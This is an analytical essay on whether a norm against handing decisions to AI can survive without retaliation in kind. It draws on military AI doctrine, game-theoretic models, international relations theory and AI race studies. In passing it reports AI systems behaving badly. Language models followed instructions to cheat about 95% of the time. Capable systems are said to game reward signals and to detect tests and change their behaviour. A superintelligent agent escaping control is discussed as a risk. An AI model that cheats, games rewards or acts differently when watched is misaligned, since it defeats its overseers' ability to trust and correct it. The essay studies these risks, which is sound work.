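# Can a norm against handing decisions to AI hold without the threat of retaliation in kind?

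## What the norm would forbid, and how retaliation deters

A norm against delegation is a shared expectation that people, not artificial intelligence (AI) systems, will make certain decisions, and that anyone who breaks it will face disapproval or punishment. Its supporters usually have grave decisions in mind, such as whom to attack in a war, but the same idea applies to a company that lets software approve loans or change the company's computer systems. Such delegation is growing. In April 2026 the US Department of Defense approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets, as Amoussou (2026) reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, based on documents seen by the news agency Bloomberg.

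Whether a norm against handing decisions to AI could last depends largely on enforcement. Governments that considered using nuclear or chemical weapons had to take into account that their enemies might respond with the same weapons. A government or company that hands decisions to AI gains an advantage and, some argue, has no retaliation in kind to fear. Assessing that argument requires clear definitions of delegation, norms and deterrence, because people use all three terms loosely.

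### Degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' AI systems by risk, lists several later scales, including the levels used for self-driving cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A coarser scale of three degrees is enough for a norm.

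At the lowest degree, **AI advises**. The system ranks options or drafts an action, and a person decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform made by Palantir. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes targeting with AI as a process in which software sorts and ranks the intelligence, analysts verify it, lawyers review the proposed strike and a commander makes the final decision. A business example is Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, when it is set to require a developer's approval before running each command.

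One degree up, **AI decides unless a person objects**. The system acts by default while a person watches and can stop it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls such weapons "operator-supervised". Once switched on, they select and engage targets without further input, but an operator can stop the engagement. A typical use is defending a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles, which the department exempts from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. Sari (2026) notes that forces have so far used autonomous systems mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Claude Code's "auto mode" gives AI the same degree of control. An automated filter replaces the approval prompt, and a developer watching the session can return to manual approval with a keystroke.

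At the highest degree, **AI decides alone**. People set the system up and may study the results, but nobody can stop the particular decision. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, gave the military news site Task & Purpose the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. He said that US adversaries are developing such weapons. In business, the self-driving company Nuro leaves coding agents running overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. The engineers still decide whether to use the code, but they have delegated the hundreds of smaller decisions that went into it.

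The same program can therefore fall under any of the three degrees, depending on its settings and on what the people around it do. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is. A norm against delegation has to prohibit a way of using machines rather than particular machines, and outsiders will find a prohibited use harder to recognize than a prohibited machine.

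Delegation of authority, in the strict sense, means letting an AI system settle a decision without any person deciding it independently. This includes cases where an operator can't decide independently, because they have two seconds and no information beyond the AI's output, and cases where an approver could but clicks "yes" out of habit. Advice can therefore turn into delegation without any change in the software.

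The best figures on how easily that happens come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with its own filter, and the testers were not working on code they cared about, so careful engineers may well refuse more often. Those caveats do not explain the decline over a session as easily. Armed forces rarely publish comparable figures, but witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control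 over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Official wording leaves the matter open. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by the news outlet NOTUS, a defense official says that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the Department of Defense's directive. Yet in that directive the department defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further operator intervention once active, and it has a procedure for approving such weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that US allies have their own formulas, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds no settled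 meaning even for "autonomous weapons". Anyone who wants to punish a breach would first have to say which of the three degrees counts as one.

### Habits, norms, treaties and laws

If officers check every target by hand because the software is poor, and stop without objection once it improves, checking was only a habit. It would have been a norm if their colleagues had objected that an officer *ought* to check. The standard definition of a norm, which the Carnegie Endowment (2017) repeats in a study of how norms work, is "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". The word "proper" distinguishes a norm from a prediction, and the phrase about identity means that a norm may apply only to certain actors, such as professional soldiers or responsible great powers. A norm is easiest to see when someone breaks it, because people who breach a norm tend to hide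 the fact or offer an excuse, which they have no need to do when they drop a habit.

A taboo is a norm so strong that breaking it is nearly unthinkable. Officials under a taboo do not weigh the pros and cons of a breach, because nobody proposes one. Most norms are weaker and depend partly on sanctions, meaning any penalties that others impose for a breach, such as public criticism, a fine, a trade ban or sabotage. Retaliation in kind is the sanction of answering a forbidden act with the same act. The others are substitute sanctions, which could replace it where it is not available.

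A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Courts and police enforce domestic law on everyone under a government's authority, but no such police exist between states. Some international law has no agreed text, because a long-standing practice can become customary law once states accept it as binding.

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Defense Department policy, not a treaty or statute, and the government can rewrite it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passes the provision, what is now policy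 will become law. Existing law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where AI may be used in making them, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

The opposite case, an expectation without a rule, has also occurred. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the department mistakenly believed the original 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons. While they believed this, some of them may have held back much as they would have under a real ban.

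In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre compare more than a century of attempts to limit weapons and conclude that it has mattered little whether a limit was legally binding. States broke binding treaties in wartime, while Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War with no agreement in place. When states do restrain themselves, they argue, the usual reason is fear that competitors will answer a violation in kind.

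### How retaliation in kind deters

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose by it. This can be done through denial, which makes the act likely to fail, or through punishment, which leaves the actor worse off even if the act succeeds. Retaliation in kind is a form of punishment.

1. *The breach is seen.* The victim has to notice the forbidden act and know who committed it.
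2. *The victim can answer.* It needs the means to do the same thing back, and the other side has to believe that it would.
3. *The answer costs more than the breach gained.* The benefit that goes to the one who commits the breach, whatever it costs everyone else, is the private gain. The answer has to outweigh it.

A line of arithmetic ties the steps together. Let *G* be the private gain, *C* the cost of the answer to the one who broke the norm, *p* the chance that the victim sees the breach, and *q* the chance that it answers once it has seen it. A breach does not pay if

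*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

If a breach is worth 10 to the violator, and the victim notices half of all breaches and retaliates against four out of five of those it notices, the retaliation has to inflict a loss of more than 25 to deter. Real governments do not calculate this neatly, and they act on what they believe these quantities to be. Still, a strong step can sometimes make up for a weak one, as when a terrible punishment deters even though it is unlikely. If any of *p*, *q* or *C* is close to zero, though, very little deterrence remains.

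The bombing of cities early in the Second World War shows how the threat of retaliation can deter attacks and then fail. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler at first held off from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind. Nobody can hide an air raid on a city, Britain had bombers that could reach Germany, and Hitler had reason to think that the damage would outweigh the benefit. Then, in August 1940, German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and both sides abandoned restraint. A threat of retaliation has to be almost automatic for anyone to believe it, so an accident can trigger it as easily as a deliberate breach.

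The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that compliance depended mainly on reciprocity. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". This pattern is consistent with deterrence but doesn't quite prove it, because armies also hold back when their own members think an act is wrong. Lamberth and Scharre note that domestic institutions make democracies somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty even after an opponent has broken it.

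Retaliation in kind has a practical advantage over other sanctions because nobody has to negotiate it. Both sides know in advance what the response will be, and the victim has its own reasons to carry it out, without a court or an alliance. But nobody can choose the size of the penalty. While a regulator can raise a fine until it hurts, a state that retaliates in kind can only do the same thing back, so *C* depends on how much that act harms its target.

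Even the first step, detecting a violation, is difficult with AI. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an autonomous weapon can look just like an ordinary one, and that a state could install forbidden software as soon as inspectors had left. A rival probably could not observe what part AI plays in commanding nuclear forces.

### What realists expect of norms

International relations scholars have long disagreed about how much a norm can do without threats behind it. The doubters are mostly realists, who hold that states follow their interests in power and security, and that a norm binds them only when it fits those interests. Their main rivals, the constructivists, reply that norms also shape what states take their interests to be.

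Classical realism is the oldest modern form of realism. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* appeared in 1948, traced the struggle for power to human nature. His version allows that statecraft can be good or bad, and that a state benefits when others see its power as legitimate. Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, note that the leading realists of the early Cold War rejected idealism but still cared a great deal about legitimacy and ideology. A classical realist can give a norm some weight, if only because open contempt for it makes power harder to use.

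Defensive realists start from the fact that no government stands above states, so each state must protect itself. Kenneth Waltz gave this structural argument its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Defensive realists argue that states want enough power to be secure, and that seeking much more tends to backfire because other states arm and form alliances in response. Mutual restraint can then be in every state's interest, provided that each can check whether the others are holding back.

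In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the offensive realist John Mearsheimer argued that a state can never be certain of another's intentions, so the safest position is to be the strongest, and great powers look for chances to gain on their rivals. On this view, they would keep a norm that denied them a real military advantage only as long as breaking it looked more dangerous than keeping it.

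Realists of every kind can explain restraint under a threat of retaliation in kind, because the threat puts restraint in a state's own interest. But suppose a state hands important decisions to AI, and its rival sees this and can do the same. If the rival's retaliation would harm the first state less than the first state has gained, what happens to the norm?

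## The case that the norm has no deterrent behind it

The argument that a norm against delegation has no deterrent behind it does not depend on rivals being unable to copy a breach. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. A state or firm that hands certain important decisions to AI gains by doing so, even after subtracting its own share of the harm.
2. An actor that would gain by breaking a norm keeps to it only if it expects a penalty larger than the gain.
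3. Rivals with no authority above them can count on only one penalty, retaliation in kind, and fear of it is what held back nuclear and chemical weapons.
4. A rival that answers delegation with delegation takes away less than the first delegator gained.
5. No substitute sanction is both likely enough and costly enough to make up the shortfall.

If all five are true, a norm against delegation will not restrain the states and firms that stand to gain by breaking it.

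Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of its premises. A critic might hold that delegation harms the delegator itself, that fines or sabotage could deter it as retaliation would, or that something other than fear kept nuclear and chemical weapons out of use. A constructivist would object to the assumption of self-interest, since a government that thinks delegation is wrong may not count its benefits as a gain. Whether copying takes away enough of the gain, by contrast, can be partly calculated.

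### A game between two rivals

In a simple model, two rival states each choose every year whether to keep some decision with people or delegate it to AI. Delegating gives the delegator a benefit *b*, imposes a loss *c* on its rival, and adds a long-run harm *h* to both, such as a higher risk of accidental war. The delegator's net gain is *b* − *h*. This example uses *b* = 5, *c* = 4 and *h* = 1. Nobody has measured these quantities, but assigning them numbers helps show what the threat of retaliation depends on.

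The table gives the first state's result, then its rival's.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps people in charge | 0, 0 | −5, 4 |
| First state delegates | 4, −5 | −1, −1 |

A state's payoff is 4 higher if it delegates, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −5 if the rival delegates. If the two meet only once, both delegate and get −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, finds the same pattern in the race to develop AI: each laboratory or state does better by speeding up, but all would do better if everyone slowed down.

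Rivals rarely meet only once, and this gives retaliation its chance. Suppose each side keeps people in charge for as long as the other does, and answers a breach by delegating for good. A breach then earns 4 in the first period and −1 in every period afterwards. How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and a loss of 1 the year after counts as 0.81. Added up, the later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so a breach does not pay if

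δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which is true when δ is at least 0.8. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ (*b* − *h*) / (*c* + *h*).

Retaliation in kind can therefore sustain the norm in this example if both governments care enough about the future. The threat is also credible, because the wronged state improves its own position from −5 to −1 by retaliating. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. At δ = 0.95, five periods of mutual delegation are enough to cancel the gain from a breach that the rival answers immediately.

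But the threat of retaliation deters a violator only if the rival notices the breach soon enough. If the violator delegates alone for *k* periods before the rival retaliates, it gains nothing only when δᵏ is at least 0.8. At δ = 0.95, δᵏ is about 0.81 after four periods and 0.77 after five, so the rival must retaliate within four periods. A violator that goes unnoticed for a fifth comes out ahead even if its rival then delegates forever. A change in software might be easier to hide for four years than a missile base. Dasdan points out that the standard proofs of cooperation in repeated games assume patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and argues that AI development does not meet these conditions.

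### When copying the breach is no punishment

The threat worked in that example because delegation did the rival a lot of damage, but much delegation does not. If a government lets AI decide who qualifies for a pension, a foreign government loses little or nothing. If *c* is 0 and the other numbers stay the same, a lone delegator still gets 4. Once the rival copies it, each side gets 5 − 2 = 3, which is better than the 0 that both had under the norm. Retaliation therefore leaves the violator with a permanent gain, so no discount factor can make it a deterrent.

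Copying punishes only if both sides are worse off when both delegate than when neither does, which requires *c* + 2*h* to exceed *b*. With *b* = 5 and *h* = 1, *c* must be more than 3. Better AI could also remove the threat. If *b* rises from 5 to 6 while the other numbers stay the same, mutual delegation gives each side 0, the same as mutual restraint. But more capable AI would probably also do more damage to a rival, so this version of the argument works only if the benefit grows faster than the damage.

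When *c* is 0, neither rival has a reason of its own to want the norm. The people who do want it, such as pensioners who would rather have a person judge their case, are not players in the game and cannot retaliate in kind.

States may also care more about their position relative to rivals than about their own absolute gains. Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that governments considering cooperation must think mainly about relative gains, because a rival that pulls ahead can turn its advantage into military power. In the first version of the game, a state that delegates alone gets 4 while its rival gets −5, a lead of 9. If the rival then delegates too, the lead shrinks to 0, but the violator never falls behind. A state that cared only about its lead would therefore break the norm at any discount factor.

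Nuclear retaliation is different because it threatens a state's survival, which Mearsheimer treats as its most basic aim. Suppose a nuclear strike would gain the attacker 5 units and nuclear retaliation would lose it 1,000. The strike is not worthwhile if the chance of retaliation exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An attacker that is 99% sure its enemy would not retaliate still faces an expected loss of 10 units, against a gain of 5.

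With *c* = 4 and δ = 0.95, the losses from permanent mutual delegation are worth 19 today, against a first gain of 4. Deterrence therefore requires a chance above 4/19, or about 21%, that the rival notices and responds in any given period. That is roughly forty times the threshold for nuclear retaliation. The nuclear cost of 1,000 is invented, like the other numbers, but any catastrophic cost gives a similar result. Doubts about whether anyone will see the breach or respond to it can decide whether deterrence works when the only response is more delegation, though they hardly matter when the response is a nuclear strike.

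A threat to do something deters only if the state making it would otherwise hold back. Few governments want to launch a nuclear strike for its own sake, so they can credibly make one depend on what an enemy does. But many governments want AI to make decisions because it is fast and cheap. A rival that expects a state to delegate anyway loses nothing more by delegating first.

### What a delegator gains

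How large *b* is in practice is harder to establish. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of why it might be large. They expect competition to push people out of one kind of decision after another. They argue that as AI systems get better at choosing investments or managing supplies, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that don't, perhaps until they can no longer compete. AI systems can work without a break, and a company can copy them for the price of the computing power. Using them also avoids most of the taxes and labour rules that come with human staff.

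Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. A state that relies on people for its defence or economic planning may lose ground to one that gives AI more power, and the advantages of moving first encourage states to hurry. They add that replacing officials with AI would benefit a state even without foreign rivals, because officials can take bribes, build up their own power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, and AI systems would do none of this if their owners kept them under control.

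This argument is based on incentives and includes no measurements of what human oversight costs. The cost surely varies with the decision. A bank that has people review every loan pays for thousands of reviews a year, but a bank whose directors decide themselves whether to buy a competitor gives up almost nothing. Competitive pressure should therefore be strongest on frequent, fast decisions and weakest on rare ones, and some of the decisions people most want to protect are rare. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes the wider theory, observing that such accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that technical progress will continue without interruption.

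Delegation can also benefit people who would be ashamed to cheat, because they may be willing to give a machine a vague goal and let it cheat for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would have earned 60.

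One group reported the die rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, some chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75% with written rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same rates among those who did. The measure may somewhat overstate cheating with the dial, since any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, but that probably doesn't explain so large a drop.

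The machines were also more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. When the instructions called for outright cheating, human agents carried them out in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in a tax-evasion task. Explicitly forbidding the cheating reduced compliance, especially when the ban came at the end of the user's own instructions.

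These results make it plausible that a commander or manager could use AI to get something done that they would not order explicitly. They do not show that delegation protects anyone from blame, because nobody in the experiments investigated or punished the cheats. Köbis and colleagues were testing whether people find dishonesty easier when they can avoid spelling it out. When participants in the die task had to put their instructions into words, they asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of people, which suggests that people are drawn to the chance to be vague rather than to AI itself.

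Some findings are also evidence against a large private gain from delegating. Given the choice, only about half of the participants delegated, and 74% of those in the later studies said they would rather do the task themselves next time. The researchers also suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which would make breaches easier to discover.

### Why a good record of compliance proves little

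Governments keep most of their treaties and seldom punish one another for breaking the others. In the 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars in what became known as the managerial school concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected change, and recommended talks and technical help instead of penalties. If they are right, norms don't need penalties to hold.

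Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the compliance record is misleading because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. They call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and most agreements are shallow. The SALT II arms treaty, for instance, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%.

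In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement, and the discount factor is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% requires a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A permanent punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19%, so a treaty with deeper cuts would collapse even if both countries preferred it.

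Downs and colleagues find the same relationship in the history of trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorizes retaliation unless every member objects. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War was ambitious but had no such mechanism. Japan broke it systematically. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about or suspected.

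One exception to this relationship is the START treaty, which cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40% with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt the cut was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and could hardly have kept up its earlier production.

If they are broadly right, whether a norm against delegation holds depends on how much it requires states to change their behaviour. Requiring a person to order any nuclear launch would be a shallow norm for a government with no wish to automate that order. An army that has bought software to find thousands of targets would face a much deeper norm if a person had to examine each one independently. Years of compliance with the first norm would be little evidence that the second would hold.

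Downs and colleagues support only half of the argument. They agree that when there is a real temptation to break a norm, the penalty must be larger than the gain from breaking it. But they also insist that the penalty need not resemble the offence, and that states can impose it through a formal institution, through domestic law or by linking one issue to another. On their account, the lack of retaliation in kind is a problem only if no other penalty would be large enough to deter a delegator.

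Realists are more doubtful that anything other than retaliation in kind will deter states from breaking the norm. Mearsheimer concludes that international institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior" and largely reflect the distribution of power. He argues that other states will punish an aggressor only if it suits them. He is writing about negotiated rules, but an unwritten norm has even fewer means of enforcement. He accepts, though, that rivals can make agreements that match the balance of power and ease their worries about cheating, and cites Cold War arms control agreements as an example.

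A norm can also survive without restraining anyone. In *Sovereignty*, Krasner calls long-standing norms that states frequently violate "organized hypocrisy" and argues that rulers act to stay in power rather than out of loyalty to international principles. A norm against delegating decisions to AI could easily become hypocritical in this sense, with governments still promising that people make the decisions while their officers approve whatever the software proposes. But Krasner also finds that leaders have usually honoured the legal side of sovereignty, so a norm that is often violated may still shape most of what states do.

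### A current case against AI arms control

The same doubts appear in today's policy debate. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) urged the United States to reject international limits on AI. Their article, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues mainly that nobody can verify such limits and that China would cheat.

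On verification, they point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article.) On cheating, they argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. If so, the United States in the game above would restrain itself alone and lose 5 in every period. They cite the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because Germany's opponents knew Germany was violating it but lacked the will to act.

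The verification problem is at least as serious for a norm that prohibits a use of AI rather than a machine. The claim about China is weaker. There is no AI treaty whose record Dodge and Hochberg could examine, so they infer that claim from China's conduct in trade, its political system and the bad faith of earlier dictatorships.

Dodge and Hochberg are also arguing against a more demanding kind of restraint, a limit on AI capability, which would stop a state from building the best systems it can. A norm against delegation would let the state build those systems and use them for advice, as long as a person made the decision. Breaking that norm would gain the state only the extra speed or savings from removing that person, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it. Instead of a capability limit, Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States deny China advanced chips, which it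 can do without Beijing's agreement.

### Firms and states

Kulveit and colleagues describe companies and governments as having much the same reason to delegate, and Dasdan treats laboratories, companies and nations as players in a single game. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a similar pattern among individual users, who each benefit from leaving tasks to AI but together lower the standards of knowledge they all depend on. Treating these actors alike makes sense when explaining why they are tempted to delegate, but it is much less convincing when explaining how a norm against delegation would be enforced.

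The argument's third premise is about rivals with no authority above them, but firms answer to governments, which can fine them or close them down. Governments have never relied on retaliation in kind to control business, such as by letting a polluter's competitors pollute. Hila accordingly proposes to remedy careless delegation with norms, backed by institutions that can enforce them. For firms, the lack of retaliation in kind matters only if the law is also weak.

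Firms may even find it harder than states to restrain themselves by private agreement. Dasdan, discussing working hours, notes that competition law in most countries forbids rivals to coordinate in ways that limit competition. Banks that agreed to keep human loan officers could violate the same laws, whereas no court would stop two governments from agreeing to keep human commanders.

Losing also has different consequences for states and companies. Mearsheimer warns against picturing international politics as a marketplace, because states that lose can face war and even destruction. Fear of that outcome may lead a government to hand decisions to AI for a small military advantage, when a company would ignore a similarly small commercial one. But countries that fall behind usually survive, whereas companies can go bankrupt within a few years. The prediction that competition will replace those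 who keep people in charge therefore fits companies better than countries.

For these reasons, evidence about firms does not transfer easily to states, or the reverse. Proof that competition forces companies to automate would not show that two nuclear powers cannot hold back, and a law that kept people in charge of lending would not show that a norm could bind armies. But the two problems affect each other. The lack of an authority above states could weaken states' authority over firms, because a government that fears falling behind a foreign rival has a reason to go easy on its own companies. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence the rules.

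## The view that delegation punishes whoever delegates

The argument that nothing sustains the norm assumes that a state gains by delegating decisions to AI. If a state loses more from an AI system's mistakes than it gains in speed or savings, it is not tempted to delegate, and no threat is needed to deter it. In the game between two rivals, this is the case where the harm to the delegator, *h*, exceeds the benefit, *b*. A state then does better by keeping people in charge, whatever its rival does.

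A built-in penalty would avoid the main weaknesses of retaliation. It would harm a state that delegates in secret as much as one that delegates openly, so nobody would have to inspect anyone's software, and it wouldn't depend on a victim's willingness to respond. But decision-makers react to the losses they expect, which may differ from the actual losses. Harm to the delegator deters only if it comes soon enough to matter to the people in charge, they can see that delegation caused it, and they bear it themselves.

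### How delegation could hurt the delegator

Accidents are the most familiar way that delegation harms whoever delegates. A program with permission to act can do damage, often to its owner's systems, before anyone notices. The extreme case is loss of control, where people can no longer constrain a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why good behaviour in tests is limited reassurance. Developers train AI with rewards that only approximate what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. The most advanced systems can also frequently detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

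A ruler or a board can also lose power without any accident. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a chain of command in which AI does everything from processing satellite data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation. The leader still issues the order, but knows only what the system supplies. People tend to defer too readily to a computer's conclusions (automation bias), and a ruler who replaced disobedient officials with AI would lose the people who could warn that the system was wrong.

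When both sides automate, their systems may escalate a crisis faster than people can stop it. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) argues that governments would struggle to signal at machine speed that they were holding fire for the moment. Lin gives the example of an AI system authorised to attack satellites. If the satellites served both conventional and nuclear forces, the victim might see the attack as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to judge whether a nuclear attack is real, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), and new missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around defences could leave them less than ten. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and officials had time to reject them.

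### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the argument furthest in *The Manhattan Trap*, which is about the race to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments understand this and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing endangers the survival it is supposed to protect.

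A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, it would probably produce an autonomous agent more powerful than any army, and losing control of that agent would threaten the state that built it. The risk of losing control would be unusually high, because a decisive lead requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the agent. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy could end it at home.

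Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. The table shows payoffs of the kind they describe, with the first state's payoff listed first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| First state races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the two unequal results the other way round. Read in the usual order, that would make holding back the best choice even against a rival that raced, which contradicts their text.)

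Racing cuts a state's result from 10 to 2 if the rival holds back, and raises it from 0 to 1 if the rival races. Let *r* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then gives an expected result of 10*r* and racing gives 2*r* + (1 − *r*), so a state should hold back whenever *r* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Because a state needs so little trust in its rival, Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough and a treaty would need hardly any enforcement.

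One of their own examples shows how the danger can fail to deter. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, with a result they consider as bad as losing control. A government that puts survival first would build it despite the danger.

Of the three dangers, only loss of control is really self-punishment, because it would harm the decision-makers along with everyone else. An attack on the project is a penalty that a rival imposes, as sabotage would be. A concentration of power would hurt citizens, but the leaders who ordered the project might gain that power themselves.

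Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which a winner that has raced runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if it considers the catastrophe at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. It will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least 8.9. Between these two ratios the states face a trust dilemma, in which each will pause only if the other does. Below 1.6, both race.

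Most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so in this model a government that fully believed in the 15% risk would pause on its own. A pause therefore depends mainly on whether governments believe in the risk, and Roussel and colleagues think the room for one is limited at present. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also argue that decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if nuclear deterrence will never fail. Governments cannot learn from experiencing a catastrophe if it can happen only once.

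The argument also applies to far fewer decisions than a general norm against delegation would. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both will be widespread. An army that automates its targeting risks serious errors, but it does not risk the country's existence with each one.

### Why leaders would keep nuclear launch to themselves

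Nuclear launch is the best example of a decision that governments would leave to humans out of self-interest alone. Lin finds no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to allow it, now or in the future.

One reason is that the risk of error is hard to remove. In November 1979 somebody accidentally loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, causing a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, since a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Recognizing the mistake required someone who could look beyond the sensors. An enemy could also deliberately feed a launch system false data. Developers couldn't train the system on past nuclear wars between nuclear-armed rivals, because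 there have been none.

The gain from delegation is small. Most military uses of AI are in support work such as logistics and medicine. In combat, armies want it mainly to find moving targets and hit them before they disappear, but nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

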